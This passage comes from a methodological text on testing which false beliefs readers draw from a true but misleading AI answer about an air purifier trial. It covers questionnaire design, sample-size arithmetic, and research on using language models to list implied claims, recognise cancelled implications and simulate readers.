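As in other funnel questionnaires, the statements come last, in random order and with a "don't know" option. Responses to the true statements and the one about removing all particles show whether people read and understood the answer. Some errors are normal even on simple material. Preston and Richards describe a study in which 2,700 people watched short television clips and misjudged about 30% of the statements about the clips.

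Some statements reveal too much about others. Readers can infer from "People who used the purifier in the trial had fewer asthma attacks" that the trial measured attacks, so each reader should see only one of these two statements. The same goes for the two about homes. For the same reason, no statement mentions the sealed chamber.

Ten of the 13 statements are false, and people who notice this may start answering "false" whenever they are unsure. Giving a random half of the readers the opposite versions of some statements to correct for agreement bias also makes the list more balanced.

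The control items about the trial match the suspect statements about the trial reasonably well. They match the statement about doctors less well, because a recommendation from doctors may be easier to believe than a five-year guarantee. The comparison with a control group therefore matters more for that statement.

If the pilot produces 30 false claims, a single reader can't judge them all carefully. Each reader could judge a random third. With 400 people per group, about 133 in each group would then see each item. A difference between 54% and 36% agreement, as in the earlier example, would still be about 3.0 times its standard error, compared with 5.2 if everyone saw the item. But with 30 items, one or two will probably show a significant difference by chance even if the answer misleads nobody, so researchers should repeat the test for any surprising result.

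Researchers who have to shorten a long list should consider both how often each belief came up in the pilot and what would happen if someone acted on it. If even one pilot reader thinks the purifier can replace an inhaler, that is enough reason to include the claim.

However, an item measures such a rare belief poorly. Suppose 2% of readers hold it after the answer, compared with 0.5% of the control group. If 90% of believers and 10% of everyone else agree with the item, 11.6% of readers and 10.4% of the control group will agree. The researcher would need about 10,700 people per group for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, compared with about 950 if only believers agreed. Asking everyone who agrees to explain what they would do with their inhaler should remove many of the careless answers, and would probably cost much less than recruiting 20,000 more people.

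## Claims proposed by language models

A language model can suggest implied claims before any reader has seen the answer. This search gives test participants no hints, and researchers can run it cheaply on hundreds of answers. But the suggestions are only predictions, so researchers still have to check whether readers believe the claims.

### From an answer to a list

Chan and colleagues propose a method called "claim expansion", in which a model lists the inferences people are likely to draw from a sentence, especially ones that don't follow logically. One of their examples is "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%." Many people would conclude that tariffs won't go up if rates do decrease, although the sentence doesn't say so. A fact-checking system would then check every inference and score the sentence by the share it could verify, but Chan and colleagues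 have not tested this. For testing readers, the list is more useful than the score, which would be 90% for a sentence with nine harmless true inferences and one dangerous false one.

A researcher could build a list for the purifier answer in four steps. First, the model lists as many inferences as it can, including doubtful ones. It then removes those with no basis in the answer and merges those that mean the same thing. Finally, people check which of the remaining claims are false and turn them into items. The table shows what might happen to five invented candidates.

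| Candidate | Result |
|---|---|
| The trial measured asthma attacks | Stays on the list |
| People in the trial had fewer asthma attacks | Stays on the list |
| Asthma attacks fell during the trial | Merges with the candidate above |
| The purifier's inventor has asthma | Drops out, because nothing in the answer suggests it |
| The purifier is good for asthma | Drops out at the last step, because nobody can show that it is false |

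A model can also describe two impressions and compare them. In *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a model describes what someone would understand from a news headline and its picture, then what they would understand from the full article. If the two differ substantially, the headline and picture count as misleading. For the purifier, the model could compare the impression left by the answer with the impression left by the trial report. This should reveal that the answer didn't mention the sealed chamber.

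Tools that extract claims for fact-checking are a poor substitute. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, which drops a sentence if the context can't resolve an ambiguity in it. That makes sense for a fact-checker, who needs to know which claim to check. But readers may interpret such a sentence differently, so a researcher looking for implied claims should collect the dropped sentences and write an item for each interpretation.

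### What follows from a text and what readers infer

*Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims that follow directly from a text's wording from claims that require something more, such as knowledge of the world. In one example, a cashier asks Alex whether he has brought a bag, and Alex curses himself for forgetting and says he needs to buy one. It is explicit that he needs to buy a bag, and implied that the shop doesn't give bags away. Havaldar and colleagues call both claims "entailed", meaning definitely correct given the text. The claim that the cashier is middle-aged is "neutral", because the text doesn't settle it.

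This definition excludes the false beliefs that a true answer can leave behind. If a text is true, any claim that is definitely correct given the text must also be true. The purifier answer therefore can't entail that the trial found fewer asthma attacks. A model that applied the definition perfectly would label this claim neutral, just like the claim that the purifier is blue.

The labels in their dataset are looser than the definition. In another example, Teresa asks her colleague Alicia whether she wants to hang out later, and Alicia says she "could do with a stiff drink". Her reply is labeled as implying that she hopes to spend time with Teresa. Most people would probably agree, but Alicia could also want to drink alone.

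The dataset contains 10,000 short texts, each with four claims that Google's Gemini Pro wrote using existing collections of implied meanings. Three of the six researchers labelled each claim in a sample of 200, and the majority agreed with the dataset's label for 93.5% of them. This shows that people who have practised with the same definitions mostly agree, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary readers would draw each inference. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that an implication may hold for some readers and not for others.

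Their results are still useful for choosing a filter. Models trained on four older datasets correctly labelled at least 90% of the explicit claims as entailed, but only 50% to 71% of the implied ones. A researcher who used such a model to remove unsupported candidate claims would also remove many inferences that people find obvious.

### What people added to two models' lists

De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, tested a procedure much like the four steps above. They used 30 short texts, 15 about social situations and 15 even shorter ones mostly about facts and events. They had two models, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini, list what each text stated and, separately, what it implied. For the implied statements, they asked for as many as possible and said that avoiding false positives was not the main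 concern. Each model then removed duplicates and reviewed its inferences one by one, correcting or discarding those it judged unsupported.

People then reviewed the results. After attention checks, 280 reviewers remained: 205 university students for the social texts and 75 online workers for the others. They classified statements as factual, deducible or wrong, marked those to remove from the final lists, and added any missing ones.

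| | Social texts, Mistral | Social texts, GPT-4o mini | Shorter texts, Mistral | Shorter texts, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements from the model (median) | 9 | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| Statements people added (median) | 13 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Model's statements that people removed | 3.3% | 4.8% | 14.1% | 5.8% |
| Additions that matched something the model had discarded | 9.6% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 5.9% |

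On the social texts, people accepted nearly everything the models had listed but added more statements than the models had produced. This gap is hard to interpret. About 34 students reviewed each list, and the counts probably combine all their suggestions, some of which only modified an existing statement. Removing a statement required at least half of the reviewers, but apparently a single reviewer could add one, so some additions may be inferences that few other people would make.

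The kind of information people added is more worrying than the amount. They often added preconditions of an event, its consequences, and characteristics of the people involved. For someone who believes that the trial found fewer asthma attacks, one such precondition is that the trial measured asthma attacks. Free answers also tend to miss such beliefs.

The models also discarded inferences that people accept. Of the statements people classified for the social texts, Mistral had rejected 22.5%, but people judged about four in five of these deducible. On the shorter texts, Mistral and people mostly rejected different statements. Mistral rejected 14.8% and people rejected 10.9%, but Mistral and the human majority agreed on rejecting only 3.0%.

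People seemed to agree with Mistral much more when the question revealed its decision. When asked whether they agreed that a particular statement should be removed, they sided with Mistral in 9 of 12 cases for the social texts and in all 12 for the shorter ones. Some may simply have accepted the suggestion, as with the chatbot that asked people to confirm its codes. Anyone who checks a model's list should therefore judge the statements without knowing which ones the model rejected.

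A more lenient filter would not have made the lists complete, because the models had never produced most of the additions. At most 12.5% of them matched something the model had discarded. A strict filter, however, can reject many deducible statements. De Santis and colleagues also ran a standard entailment classifier, which accepted between 17% and 72% of the statements people had called deducible, depending on the model and the type of text.

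The models also made some real mistakes. In one text, Robin knows that Kai wants her to like an outfit, and says that she loves it. The procedure recorded "Robin loves the outfit" as a fact, which people judged wrong. The same mistake could turn "the manufacturer says it prevents attacks" in an AI answer into a claim that the purifier prevents attacks. Some readers may infer this, but it should be listed as an implied claim, not a stated one.

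### Results with newer models

Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini are from 2024. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had investigated. The models had to write the interpretation each message was likely to encourage. Depending on the model, between 84% and 97% of the interpretations fully matched a reference version, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate.

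This suggests that current models are good at finding the main misleading message of a text, but the test was fairly easy because the models also received a description of the context. For example, one message from a US governor said that credit card debt had passed $1 trillion for the first time. The description added that he had posted the figure while criticising President Biden's economic policies and had connected it to "Bidenomics", which left the models little to infer.

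GPT-5.6 Sol helped draft the reference interpretations and human annotators checked them, so they are also not data from readers, and they probably favour interpretations that a model is likely to generate. Each message had only one reference interpretation, so a model could score 97% on Yi's test without finding a second misunderstanding. Someone testing the purifier answer needs a list that includes less obvious beliefs, such as the one about doctors.

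The models were much worse at identifying how a message misled, for instance by omission or exaggeration. They also did poorly at recognising messages that were not misleading, although there were only 63 of these. False alarms do little harm when readers will test every candidate, but they would matter more if a company used the model's judgement to decide which answers to change.

### When a later sentence takes an implication back

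A researcher who edits a misleading answer wants to cancel an implication, for example by adding that the trial took place in a sealed chamber and did not measure asthma. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice such cancellations. In one example, Bo offers help, and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could buy them. Aya then cancels the implication by adding that Cai must have got around to it by now.

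The test had 271 items from invented dialogues, real telephone conversations and newspaper articles. People rated how likely each implied claim was, with or without the cancelling sentence. The models, which included versions up to GPT-5.4, chose between true and false.

| | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the implication, invented dialogues | 91% | 81% |
| Recognised the implication, real conversations | 78% | 60% |
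| Recognised the cancellation, real conversations | 92% | 84% |
| Recognised both, real conversations | 72% | 40% |

The scoring probably exaggerates some of these gaps because it was stricter for models than for people. A model had to prefer "true" to "false", while people counted as recognising an implication if they rated it above their own average, which included their low ratings for cancelled claims.

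Models did better on the newspaper articles, which implied causes and are closer to the purifier answer. The best model recognised 94% of these implications and people recognised 90%, but there were only 31 items, so the difference is about one item.

Some models also recognised implications without seeing the sentence meant to create them. For sentences with "some", which usually implies "not all", two models got every item right from the implied claim alone. A model might likewise suggest "doctors recommend this" for almost any health product. That claim can be a good candidate, but the model's suggestion doesn't show that this particular answer implies it. If the model proposes the same claim for the edited answer, it may also have missed the cancellation. A researcher should test an edit on readers even if the model's list didn't change.

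### Simulated readers

A researcher can also use a model to simulate a reader, by describing a person and asking how that person would respond to the items. This goes further than suggesting claims, because the output looks like data on how many people believe each claim.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated readers with 391 people in the UK. The participants rated their agreement with statements on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after reading three forum comments on each topic. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, received each person's details, first rating and the same comments, and predicted the second rating.

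Overall, five of the six models did not clearly overestimate or underestimate agreement. But their average error for an individual was 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale, and the sixth model's was 0.90. The simulations generally produced too many neutral ratings, and they changed ratings more often than people did but by smaller amounts. The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no relation to people's rankings.

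If this also happened with beliefs about the purifier trial, simulated readers would overstate how many people the answer influenced, and understate both how strongly it influenced them and how many came away certain of something false. The pattern may not carry over, because opinions about basic income are different from beliefs about what a trial measured. However, the models did best when they were given each person's first rating. When they had to guess it from traits such as age, education and personality, all six got the distribution wrong, and their second ratings were then wrong too. If someone forms a belief while reading the purifier answer, there is no earlier rating to give the model.

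Simulated readers are also a doubtful way to test item wording. For some topics, ratings from three of the models changed differently depending on whether the statement supported or opposed the proposal. Pohl and colleagues found no clear effect of this kind on how much real people changed their ratings.

*KnowledgeGain* (2026) builds mistakes into its simulated readers, who answer multiple-choice questions about science news from an imperfect memory. One instruction tells the model to reconstruct the story from a typical pattern and accidentally swap a key detail, such as the cause. Such readers may help to show which of two articles states a fact more clearly, but not how many real readers would get the fact wrong, because the number of errors depends partly on the instructions.

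### What a second model adds

A second model can fill some of the gaps in the first model's list. Suppose each model misses half of the false beliefs. If their omissions are independent, both will miss a given belief 25% of the time. If the omissions have a correlation of 0.77, both will miss it about 44% of the time, so the second model adds little.

The 0.77 figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, which would reduce the 44% to about 28–33%. Forecasting is a different task, so these numbers are only an illustration. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Better models may therefore share more of their remaining gaps.

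The results from De Santis and colleagues also support this. On the social texts, about four of Mistral's nine statements had a match among GPT-4o mini's six. Combining the two lists would have given about 11 statements, two more than Mistral's list alone, while people added 13 to Mistral's list. The overlap between the models would also have made the lists look more complete than they were. The calculation used earlier for two human judges gives 9 × 6 / 4, or about 14 statements in total, but either model's list plus people's additions to it comes to 22. These are rough comparisons of medians, and the 22 depends on how many people reviewed the lists.

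The model that wrote the answer may be especially poor at finding the answer's implied claims. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often leave errors in their own text that they correct in someone else's. The study's measure of this "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across the models tested, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. This evidence is indirect, because overlooking a plain error is different from overlooking an implication. Pasting the answer into a new conversation as another person's text might help. But if the model wrote "in a trial" because it assumed that the trial had measured asthma, it may repeat that assumption. Giving it the trial report would correct this.

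For these reasons, a model's list works better alongside readers' replies than in place of them. A few unnecessary items are worth including if the list also adds one belief that no pilot reader mentioned.

### Testing the model's list against readers

Researchers can measure how much a model's list of claims misses by comparing it with open-ended answers that the model wasn't given. They should save the list before collecting these answers, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards. They should also limit its length, since a model could cover almost anything by proposing hundreds of claims. People who don't know which claims came from the model then match the claims with the answers.

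This comparison would treat every belief that readers hold but don't mention as a mistake by the model. New readers and a control group should therefore judge the false claims from both lists as closed-ended items, mixed with control items. Suppose the readers' replies contain 20 false claims and the model's list contains 25, with 12 in common. The second test might give these invented results:

| Where the claim came from | Claims tested | Claims that readers accepted more often than the control group |
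|---|---|---|
| Both lists | 12 | 10 |
| Readers' replies only | 8 | 5 |
| Model's list only | 13 | 4 |

Judged only by the readers' free answers, the model found 12 of 20 claims (60%), and 13 of its suggestions look useless. The closed-ended test confirms 19 claims, of which the model found 14 (74%) and the free answers contained 15 (79%). The four that only the model found would have justified using it. The 74% and 79% are probably too high, because the 19 claims exclude any beliefs that both the model and the free answers missed. Like any test with a long list of items, this one can also miss rare beliefs and confirm a claim or two by chance.

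One answer can't show how good a model is in general, so researchers would need to repeat the test on many answers about different subjects. To check whether models are worse at finding the implied claims in their own answers, researchers could have two models each write half of the answers and propose claims for all of them. If each model finds fewer of the confirmed claims in its own answers than the other model does, models should not propose test items for their own answers.
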